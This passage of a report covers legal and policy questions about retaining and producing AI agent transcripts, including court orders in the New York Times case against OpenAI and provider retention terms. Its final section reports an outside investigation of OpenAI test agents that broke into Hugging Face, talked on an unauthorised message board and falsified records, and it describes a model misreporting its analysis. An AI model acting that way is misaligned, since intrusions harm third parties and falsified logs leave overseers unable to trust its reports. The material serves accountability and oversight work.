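NovaFabric, the recorder whose secret scanner missed connection strings, keeps much of the text that Soei leaves out. One purpose is to replay a run using the recorded tool results instead of contacting the real systems again, which requires that text. In an October 2026 report, Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes two formats: a Run Capsule, which is a folder of files recording a run, and an Evidence Bundle, a signed export for auditors. By default, the agent carries on if the recorder fails, so a signed capsule may still have gaps.

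| Format | Session text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Soei ledger | Never stored | Prototype for one agent product |
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Stored only if the user turns it on | In development |
| NovaFabric Run Capsule | Stored for replay | Released, but the format isn't final |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Depends on the event and the risk | Final draft in June 2026 |

None of these is an accepted standard for agent records yet. A company could combine two of them by keeping replayable capsules for a few weeks, while engineers are still likely to need them, and a ledger without session text for six months or longer. It would have to build the ledger before deleting the capsules and store the two under separate access rules so that someone who only needs the ledger can't open the full text.

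## When a court orders AI logs to be kept or handed over

Once a US company has reason to expect a lawsuit, it has to keep whatever may be relevant to the case, even if its own retention rules or its promises to customers call for deletion. In the leading dispute over AI records, *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a court made OpenAI keep chats that its users had deleted, and later hand over 20 million conversations. The same rules of evidence apply to agent sessions.

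### Litigation holds and discovery

A company must suspend routine deletion of relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without a court order. This is called a litigation hold. During discovery, the stage before trial, each side must hand over relevant records it holds or controls when the other side requests them. Requests must be proportionate, so a judge weighs the value of the records against the cost of producing them and the privacy of the people in them.

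A promise to delete chats within 30 days normally gives way to a legal duty to keep them or hand them over. The company made that promise to its customers, and the other side in the lawsuit never agreed to it. If the promise took priority, a company could avoid handing over evidence by promising customers to delete it. Most privacy policies, including OpenAI's, warn users that legal obligations may require disclosure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Even the GDPR has exemptions for legal demands.

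A party generally has to produce only records that exist, not data that nobody stored. Exceptions are rare, but in 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to start saving visitor data that had previously passed only through its servers' memory.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI products. Its case is now one of about a dozen before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as possible evidence that it had reproduced articles.

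In January 2025 Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve every log, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore required it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

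In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that this meant disregarding legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments. It also argued that the tens of billions of chats it still had were enough. In a second *Order*, on 16 May, Wang (2025) responded with a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such users exist, a sample of the remaining chats would miss them. Stein upheld the order in June, calling this a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The inference is plausible, but people delete chats for many reasons, and Wang had asked the parties to propose a way to test whether the deleted chats differed.

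OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the services affected:

| Service | Did OpenAI have to keep content due for deletion? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API without zero data retention | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| API with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI had not stored it |

Data that a provider keeps under an exception to zero data retention may be open to discovery. For example, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in “Zero Data Retention” for its AI* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a safety system that can leave customers' data on their own infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A court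 could still order a customer to produce data stored there.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), an agreement that the court approved in October, ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, many of them apparently news sites. So if someone in Chicago deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI probably still had it after that duty ended. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open this data.

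### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. OpenAI began removing names and other identifiers from the conversations. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about whether the publishers would get the whole sample or only the chats related to their articles.

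In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) relied most heavily on the interests of the people who wrote the chats, who were not parties to the case and had no opportunity to object. Removing identifiers would still leave confidential source code, trading strategies and medical details in the text. OpenAI proposed to search the sample for passages matching the publishers' work, hand over the matches, and describe the rest using software that sorts chats into categories. Using figures from the publishers and their expert, it estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million chats, or 200 to 1,200, were specifically relevant. It also pointed out that the Times had so far kept its own staff's AI chats out of discovery.

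In a letter to Wang, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) replied that the removal of identifiers and a protective order, which restricts who may see evidence and how they may use it, already protected users. Their stronger argument was that OpenAI had made the logs an issue through its defence of fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. That defence relies partly on the claim that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' work. To test that claim, the publishers would need to see ordinary chats as well as those that repeat an article. They denied having conceded that 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant.

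In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December refused to reconsider. Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out their reasons. Wang found that chats without any of the publishers' text could still be relevant to fair use, and that three safeguards protected users: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifiers, and the protective order. Stein found no legal authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

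OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court faulted a judge for ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting the order to relevant ones. Stein found that case different because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, while ChatGPT's users had given their text to OpenAI voluntarily.

The judges had good reason to find the logs relevant, since a company shouldn't be the only one to search the evidence for its own defence. The safeguards are less convincing. A smaller sample doesn't protect the people whose chats are in it, and removing names often leaves enough detail to identify someone. Much of the protection therefore depends on the publishers' lawyers and experts following the protective order and keeping the data secure.

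### Redactions and missing chats

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions. According to the publishers' later motion, Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text.

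In July, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, including over a million that the plaintiffs had chosen for the sample, which it replaced with others. They also allege that it destroyed nearly all its API logs, and that it said it couldn't search its chats while it held a separate set of 78 million without identifiers. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying.

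OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its conduct routine for heavily litigated cases. OpenAI's reasons for losing the chats matter because, under the federal rules, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them.

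OpenAI now uses the sample in its defence. In September it asked Stein to decide the case without a trial, saying that the 20 million logs contained only 24 verbatim reproductions, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). OpenAI could not have calculated that rate, about one in 830,000, without the chats it had called irrelevant to the publishers' claims. But the count leaves out close paraphrases, and it could be too low if the missing chats differed from their replacements. Hendrix reports that the request was still pending in November.

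### Are exchanges with an AI tool privileged?

Some records are exempt from discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant who knew he was the target of an investigation used Claude to write reports on possible defence arguments. According to the law firm O'Melveny, his lawyers said that the reports drew on information from them and that he later shared the reports with them. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's terms let the company disclose users' data to others, and that Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to prepare the reports.

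The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT. The judge treated them as work product and found that she had not waived the protection by using ChatGPT, because it is a tool and not an adversary. The two outcomes are partly compatible, because someone without a lawyer has to prepare the case alone. Sharing information with an outsider can also destroy attorney-client privilege, but work product generally loses its protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to. Both are trial-court rulings and don't bind other courts.

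A company would have a better argument for privilege than Heppner had if its agent worked on a lawyer's instructions, under a contract that keeps the agent's data confidential. But if the agent reads a privileged memo along with ordinary project files, someone will have to separate the two before the company produces the transcript.

### What changes with agent sessions

There is no well-known 2026 case in which a party sought agent transcripts as evidence. The publishers have also asked Microsoft for logs, according to the law firm McKool Smith, but they want them as evidence of what its AI products wrote. The May 2025 order probably covered some agent sessions, because many agents reach OpenAI's models through its API. According to OpenAI's objection, Wang told the parties to avoid privacy problems with API logs by using classifiers and information other than the content. The same approach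 would be a sensible starting point for agent sessions.

Stein's point about voluntary disclosure is much weaker for an agent's tool results. The clinic software firm's patients never gave their appointment details to a model provider, and a security tester's client never gave one the server names that appear in the tester's session. Both are more like the people on the *Rajaratnam* wiretaps, who did not know that anyone was recording them.

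A confidentiality agreement with another company doesn't normally block discovery, though it may require the firm to warn that company so it can ask the court for protection. A court can allow only outside lawyers and experts to see competitors' material. The parties could also start with an event log, use it to identify the steps in dispute, and exchange the full text of only those steps. Before handing over any transcript, the firm should remove credentials that don't matter to the case, and rotate them even though they have been removed.

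The duty to produce a session depends on who controls each copy. The publishers say OpenAI denied controlling ChatGPT Enterprise logs. A party that wants those logs may have to demand them from the business customer.

### A 30-day deletion rule and a lawsuit on day 20

Suppose the clinic software firm deletes each agent session after 30 days. On day 0 the agent repairs the import script. On day 20 a US clinic sues, claiming the repair moved patients' appointments to the wrong dates.

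The firm still has every session since day −10. It must keep those that may be relevant, such as any session in which an agent worked on the import job, and it can go on deleting the rest. The safest course is to copy the relevant sessions to a restricted store that same day. The firm also has to stop deletion on the developer's laptop and in its monitoring service, and ask the model provider for any copy it holds. If nobody acts, the session from day 0 will be deleted on day 30.

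A court would not normally penalise the firm for deleting sessions before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. But if the clinic's lawyer threatened to sue on day 12, the firm's duty to preserve records probably began then. Between days 12 and 20 the firm deleted the sessions from about day −18 to day −10, and these might have included earlier work on the same script.

If the firm carelessly loses the day 0 session and no other copy can replace it, the court can order measures to repair any harm to the clinic's case, such as letting the clinic tell the jury about the loss. If the firm deleted the session to keep it from the clinic, the court can tell the jury to presume that the session was unfavourable to the firm, or decide the case against the firm.

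If the firm had never stored its sessions anywhere, it would have had nothing to preserve on day 20, but also no transcript to show that the agent's repair was correct. Turning off recording on day 21 would look like an attempt to avoid creating evidence.

The firm can ask for a protective order and replace the patients' names before giving the clinic's lawyers a copy of the saved session. Once the case and any appeal are over, someone has to lift the hold, or the patients' details will stay in the restricted store indefinitely.

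## Provider terms and a company's own rules for transcripts

On day 20 the clinic software firm could stop its own deletions, but the model provider would still delete its copy when the provider's terms required. Those terms depend on the plan as well as the company. Two developers at the same firm can run Claude Code on the same project under different terms if one of them signs in with a personal account.

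### Retention, training and access by plan

The table compares the terms for coding agents and gives the date the company published them or someone recorded them. Most of Anthropic's business terms come from its *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization's data?* The main documents for OpenAI are its guide to API data and *How your data is used to improve model performance*. GitHub's retention periods come from Microsoft, and Cursor's terms come from its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. The Google entries come from an independent guide, *AI Data Retention & Training Opt-Out Guide*, and are less certain than the rest. ZDR stands for zero data retention, and a dash marks missing information.

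| Plan and date | Default retention | Training | Flagged content | ZDR | Staff access | Audit and export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic consumer (May 2026) | 30 days, or five years with training on | If the user's setting allows it | – | No | – | No administrator |
| Anthropic Team and Enterprise (May to December 2026) | 30 days; saved sessions until deleted | Only by opt-in | Two years | Claude Code on Enterprise, with approval | No log for customers | Enterprise: full transcripts |
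| Anthropic API (December 2026) | Up to 30 days | Only by opt-in | Two years | With approval; not the newest models or hosted agents | Safety reviews and incidents; log on request | Activity records only |
| OpenAI individual (undated) | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out | Longer if safety requires it | No | – | No administrator |
| OpenAI Business and Enterprise (2025 to 2026) | Enterprise: administrators choose, 90 days or more; Business: each user decides whether to keep chats | Only by opt-in | – | Local Codex on Enterprise | Authorised staff, for listed reasons | Enterprise: 30 days of Codex logs; Business: none |
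| OpenAI API (November 2026) | 30 days; some features until deleted | Only by opt-in | Longer if needed to prevent harm | With approval; not files, batches or hosted agents | Authorised staff, for listed reasons | No Codex sessions |
| Google individual (April 2026) | – | Yes, unless the user opts out | – | No | – | No administrator |
| Google business (April 2026) | Administrators choose | No | – | None listed | – | – |
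| GitHub individual (April 2026) | 28 days outside the editor | Yes, unless the user opts out | – | – | – | No administrator |
| GitHub Business and Enterprise (July 2026) | None in the editor, 28 days elsewhere | No | – | – | – | Enterprise: prompts, responses and tool calls |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode off (June 2026) | No period given | Yes | – | No | – | – |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode on (September 2026) | Some code, temporarily | No | Model provider's policy applies | Yes, except for marked models | – | – |

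Whether a provider trains on session transcripts depends more on the type of login than on the product. The Prompt Factory's *Do AI Coding Agents train on your data?* explains that Google may train on sessions from the free tier of Gemini CLI, but not on those that use a paid API key or a business licence. GitHub began training on individual users' Copilot sessions on 24 April 2026. GitHub says it doesn't use private repositories "at rest", but code that Copilot reads from one during a session can become training data. GitHub may share this data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers.

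OpenAI's training opt-out for individuals doesn't change Codex's separate setting for training on full environments. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, the whole conversation may still be used for training.

For the API, Anthropic's December document says that the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its newest models, but its other page allows retention for up to 30 days. A customer without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement should assume that content is kept for 30 days.

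According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, the company extended its Compliance API, an export service for auditors, to full transcripts of Claude Code sessions in August 2026. For sessions on developers' own machines, Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the customer has set a shorter period. An enterprise administrator who knew only the 30-day rule could accidentally keep six years of transcripts.

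### Agent features that need storage

Ordinary requests include the whole session history, but many agent features require the provider to store data. Even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and data from its code execution containers for up to 30. It keeps uploaded files and the sessions of agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. OpenAI excludes much the same features from ZDR.

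Developers may get no warning when they use an excluded feature. Anthropic's API rejects most such requests on accounts configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but on standard ZDR accounts the request generally succeeds and Anthropic stores the data. Upgrading Anthropic's web search tool can have this effect, because versions from February 2026 onwards run code to filter their results and so fall outside ZDR unless the developer turns the filtering off.

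Retention also depends on where a developer starts a task. Vaughan's *Codex CLI in Regulated Environments* (2026) reports that ZDR covers Codex on a developer's own machine, while cloud tasks started from a browser or the messaging service Slack follow the workspace's retention setting. OpenAI's app listing on Slack gives a minimum of 90 days for that setting. Retention for local sessions is not entirely clear, because OpenAI's *Governance* describes audit logs, kept for up to 30 days, that contain the prompts and responses of Codex users who sign in through ChatGPT. A firm that relies on ZDR should ask OpenAI in writing whether those logs cover its local sessions.

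### Compulsory retention for Anthropic's newest models

Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its most capable models. These range from Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, released in June 2026, to version 5.2 of both, added on 9 November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Amazon and Google hold the data on their own platforms.

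Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it keeps data because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 300 would work is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. A system can't count the attempts if it discards each request after checking it.

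By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records every access.

OpenAI decided in August to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models, a contrast Axios drew at the time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts the same argument about patterns across requests but proposes a different solution, Private Safety Processing. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, automated systems search it, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected misuse. However, OpenAI's November terms let it withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers after written notice. Its staff may then read flagged content if OpenAI considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

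In September Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review the alerts. Until the arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for internal work.

So the safety argument justifies keeping the text for a while, but it doesn't require the provider to hold it. If the customer holds it instead, the reviewers may be colleagues of the person misusing the model, and the customer has another 30-day store of transcripts to protect.

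A company with ZDR can confine compulsory retention to one workspace (a separate area of its Anthropic account) and use older models elsewhere. It can't use the default workspace for this, because that workspace always follows the organisation's setting.

### Sessions missing from audit exports

A session may have taken place even if it is missing from a provider's export. Anthropic's export leaves out Claude Code on the web, sessions through its developer platform or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and local sessions under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's export leaves out Codex sessions that use an API key. With either provider, if a developer switches from a company login to an API key, their sessions after the switch won't appear in the export.

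The exports also differ in content. OpenAI lists prompts and responses but not tool results, where many secrets enter a transcript. According to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026), its export includes tool calls and covers every Copilot client, but is available only to enterprise customers that manage their employees' accounts.

OpenAI's export for Enterprise customers holds 30 days of logs, and OpenAI advises customers who want a longer record to download the logs continuously. ChatGPT Business, a cheaper plan for teams, has no export. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* adds that administrators on this plan can't turn off shared links. Any colleague in the workspace who has a link can open the conversation, possibly with its images and files. A colleague who continues the conversation creates a private copy, which presumably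 remains after the author deletes the link.

### Privacy Mode and Cursor's suppliers

Cursor's users reach most models through Cursor, even if they use their own API key. Privacy Mode therefore governs both Cursor's copies of a transcript and its suppliers' copies.

With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may train on prompts, code and editing actions. Companies that run models for it, including Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks, may temporarily store inputs and outputs to improve performance, and Cursor says this data "is deleted after use". In that promise, Cursor doesn't mention files that it stores and shares itself, such as the traces that led the attacker from Fireworks to Cursor.

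With Privacy Mode on, Cursor doesn't train on the data. Its agreements also forbid model providers to store the data, except when Cursor marks a model as lacking zero data retention (ZDR) or a conversation triggers an abuse detector. According to a support email posted in *Sharing code in new privacy mode*, the newer version of Privacy Mode lets Cursor itself store some code temporarily to run its features, whereas an older version ruled out all code storage.

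Providers also change these terms. In August 2026, ConductAtlas recorded that Cursor had removed its statement that readable code ceased to exist after indexing. Customers can no longer cite that statement, though its removal doesn't prove that Cursor changed its practice.

### A policy for a firm with 200 developers

In an invented example, a payroll software company in Munich has 200 developers who each run about three agent sessions a working day, or roughly 130,000 sessions a year in total. At the average size in Khan and Kumar K S's study, a year of raw transcripts would take up about 220 GB. The company won't need to delete any of them to save on storage costs, so it has to set the limits itself.

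| Record | Kept for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 7 days on the laptop, 30 days in an encrypted central store | The developer who ran the session; two named incident responders, with approval |
| Redacted copy | 90 days | The same developer; three named engineers who maintain the agents |
| Event log | 12 months | Four named security analysts, with codes in place of developers' names |
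| Incident evidence | Until the case closes, with a review every 90 days | The investigators and lawyer named in the case file |

Thirty days is long enough to debug most failures and to check the event log against the full text. At that limit, the store holds about 12,600 raw sessions at any time, and it would be a serious loss if an intruder copied them. The company can keep the event log longer because it contains no session text. A lawsuit suspends these deletion dates for the sessions concerned.

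The company also has to apply its rules to the copies its providers keep. It sets Anthropic's retention period to 30 days instead of six years and downloads OpenAI's logs every day. It allows only company logins because Anthropic doesn't apply a company's zero data retention (ZDR) to sessions under a personal account. Claude Code's managed settings can enforce this login rule. Work with real payroll records stays in a ZDR workspace without hosted agents, batches or file uploads.

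**Exceptional access.** An incident responder who needs a raw transcript must name the session, the question they need to answer and one of four reasons: a security incident, a legal duty, suspected serious misconduct, or a fault they can't diagnose from the redacted copy. The data protection officer and the head of security must both agree, and neither may approve their own request. Access ends after 48 hours. The company tells the developer within five working days, unless that would undermine an investigation.

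Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a useful model for logging who reads transcripts. For eligible customers, Anthropic records each time an employee views their content, with one of two permitted reasons, and gives them the record within two business days. The record includes the employee's department but not their name. The payroll company's log should name the reader, partly to stop people from browsing colleagues' sessions. It should also record searches, because a search for someone's name can reveal something even if the reader opens no transcript. The data protection officer checks the log every month, and the incident responders can't edit it.

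**Credentials.** A scanner checks each transcript as it arrives in the store. When it finds a credential, the owner has an hour to rotate it if it opens a live system, or a day if not. The company then checks whether anyone else used the credential. The incident ticket records the credential's type and a fingerprint, so staff can find other sessions that contain it. For passwords, a hash that also needs a secret key is a better fingerprint than an ordinary hash, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. A thief could work out a password from an ordinary hash by hashing millions of likely passwords and comparing the results.

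**Vendors.** Besides the contract that data protection law requires, the company sets these conditions for sending transcripts to a vendor:

- The vendor receives a redacted copy for one stated task, never a standing key to the store.
- The company first scans the copy, rotates any credentials it finds and has someone read a sample.
- Access works only from agreed addresses and ends on a fixed date, when the vendor confirms in writing that it has deleted every copy, including backups.
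- The vendor doesn't train on the transcripts or pass them to another company without written permission.
- The vendor reports a suspected breach within 24 hours, even if it believes that the intruder took only test data.

### A manager wants to assess a developer

A team leader who thinks a developer works slowly might ask for three months of her session transcripts. The company should refuse, because it collected them for debugging and security. Routinely using transcripts to judge employees could also make the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

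In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, has a say over technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone, so the company needs the council's agreement before it opens the central store. That agreement should prohibit using transcripts in appraisals.

European human rights law also limits what an employer may read. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company dismissed an engineer after reading private messages he sent from a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy because they had not checked whether the company had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method.

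The transcripts would also be a poor measure of her work. A long session may result from a difficult bug, a slow test or a careful developer. OpenAI leaves lines of code out of its Codex reports because the number is a poor indicator of productivity and can reward the wrong behaviour. It also leaves out the share of suggestions that users accept, which is almost always close to 100%. Yet the Codex dashboard has a table that ranks users by credits, tokens and current streak. The company should restrict access to that table too, because the team leader could use it to rank the developers without opening a transcript.

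Surveillance could also weaken security. Developers ask an agent basic questions that they might not ask a colleague. If they expect a manager to read those questions, some will switch to personal accounts, where the company cannot export the transcripts and the provider may train on the company's code.

The team leader can review the developer's finished work and talk to her about it. If the company wants to know how well its developers use agents, it can publish totals from the event log for large groups, such as the share of sessions that ended without a test. But a concrete suspicion of serious misconduct, such as copying salary records, could justify a request for exceptional access to particular sessions.

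### A vendor wants training data

The supplier of the company's code review tool offers a 30% discount in return for 5,000 transcripts to train its model. The policy forbids this because the supplier would use the transcripts for its own product rather than to do work for the company. The transcripts may include the salaries and bank details of employees of the company's customers, who have never heard of the supplier. The transcripts also show how the company calculates pay, which might help a competitor that uses the same tool.

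Redaction wouldn't solve the problem, because a filter could still miss something in 5,000 sessions. A discount is small compensation for that risk, since the company can't undo the training once the supplier has done it.

The company could instead offer a smaller set of sessions recorded on a test system, with invented employees and a simplified pay formula. The contract would allow training only on this set, and the other conditions would still apply. If the supplier insists on real sessions, the company should pay the full price.

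### A security team needs a session from four months ago

On 1 December the security team finds that someone has been using a database password since early August. An agent worked with that database on 3 August, and the team wants to know whether the session exposed the password and whose records the agent retrieved. The company deleted the raw transcript after 30 days and the redacted copy after 90.

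The event log still shows that the agent read a settings file at 14:02 and queried the payroll table at 14:05. If the scanner found the password at the time, a ticket also records the password's fingerprint and rotation date. But a stolen password that still worked in December suggests the scanner missed it. The log can't show which password the settings file contained or which rows the query returned.

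The model provider probably can't help, because the policy keeps work on real payroll records in a zero-data-retention (ZDR) workspace. The provider should have no copy of this session unless it flagged the session as misuse. Keeping the archive at Anthropic's six-year default would have made no difference, because the archive doesn't include local sessions under ZDR.

Without the transcript, the team has to rotate every credential that the agent could have read. If the query returned 12 employees' records from a table of 40,000, the company might have to warn all 40,000 people because it can't identify the 12. Database logs might narrow the list if they record the query and the company has kept them long enough.

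The policy should therefore change. Sessions in which an agent touches live payroll data could go into a sealed store for 180 days, encrypted with a key that two people must use together. If one session in 20 qualifies, the store would hold about 3,900 transcripts, compared with 77,000 if the company kept every session for that long. These would be the company's most sensitive sessions, and they would already be deleted if a theft were discovered after seven months. The exception is still worth making for a payroll company, because it has to be able to tell people whether someone has taken their bank details. Keeping agents away from live records wherever a test database will do would be better still, and would leave fewer sessions to seal.

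## Giving outside investigators access to transcripts

The payroll company's rules for exceptional access are written for investigations by its own staff. When a company's agents have harmed someone else, outsiders have good reason to want an independent account. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then let three outside researchers read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

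### The terms of access at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 29 July, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had received and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure.

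The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. The transcripts included the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from them.

The three investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. This is a weaker conflict of interest than a fee would be, because the credits went toward the analysis itself. They were more concerned about future access, since METR depends on companies inviting it in. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from doing so affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal duty to admit investigators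 after a serious incident would reduce that pressure.

Working on the premises limited the number of new copies. After the first visit, OpenAI sent the investigators their partial draft and some supporting material, and they finished writing elsewhere. The arrangement also made it hard for them to return to the data. They couldn't repeat some early experiments on the fuller dataset they received later, and they ran out of time to read much of the output from several searches.

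### What OpenAI removed from the published report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public version of the report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures, details of how the main model was trained and used, and parts of the investigators' methods.

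The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful because readers can't judge the importance of text they haven't seen, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgement. A paraphrase is also harder to check than a quotation when the question is what an agent understood about its own conduct.

### How missing transcripts limited the conclusions

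| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of relevant agent activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown |
| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had assembled the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. Such a search can miss agents that contributed to the attack in less obvious ways. After the first visit, Wijk and colleagues reported that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data were.

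They could test this because the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and OpenAI had supplied a separate copy of its contents. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six. A sample of 15 is too small to give a precise estimate, and six matches are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 16% to 68%. OpenAI therefore repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of them.

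The investigators had already proposed a broader dataset on 3 August, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing one because collecting the rest would take substantial extra time. After the second draft, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had used a simple search to find test runs that mentioned the message board's location, much as the investigators had suggested. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. Some activity was still missing because transcripts ended early or lost a stretch when an agent's computing environment was reset.

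The extra data changed the findings as well as the investigators' confidence in them. Until the third visit, they had thought a name that appeared throughout the messages referred to a project phase, but it was an agent's name. They could now put events in order and work out who had written and read each message. They discovered that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that agents had falsified, although every case they found was a small test. A record that an agent can alter is weak evidence, so companies should write logs to a system the agent cannot access.

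Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

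Other companies could use the completeness test too. Suppose the payroll company's agents may have emailed salary records to the wrong people. An outside investigator could pick 100 emails at random from the mail server's records and look for the transcript of the session that sent each one. If 40 have no matching transcript, the company has to find the missing ones before anyone draws conclusions from the rest. A hash-chained log wouldn't replace this test, because an intact chain doesn't show that the company has handed over every transcript.

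### Anthropic's redactions in November

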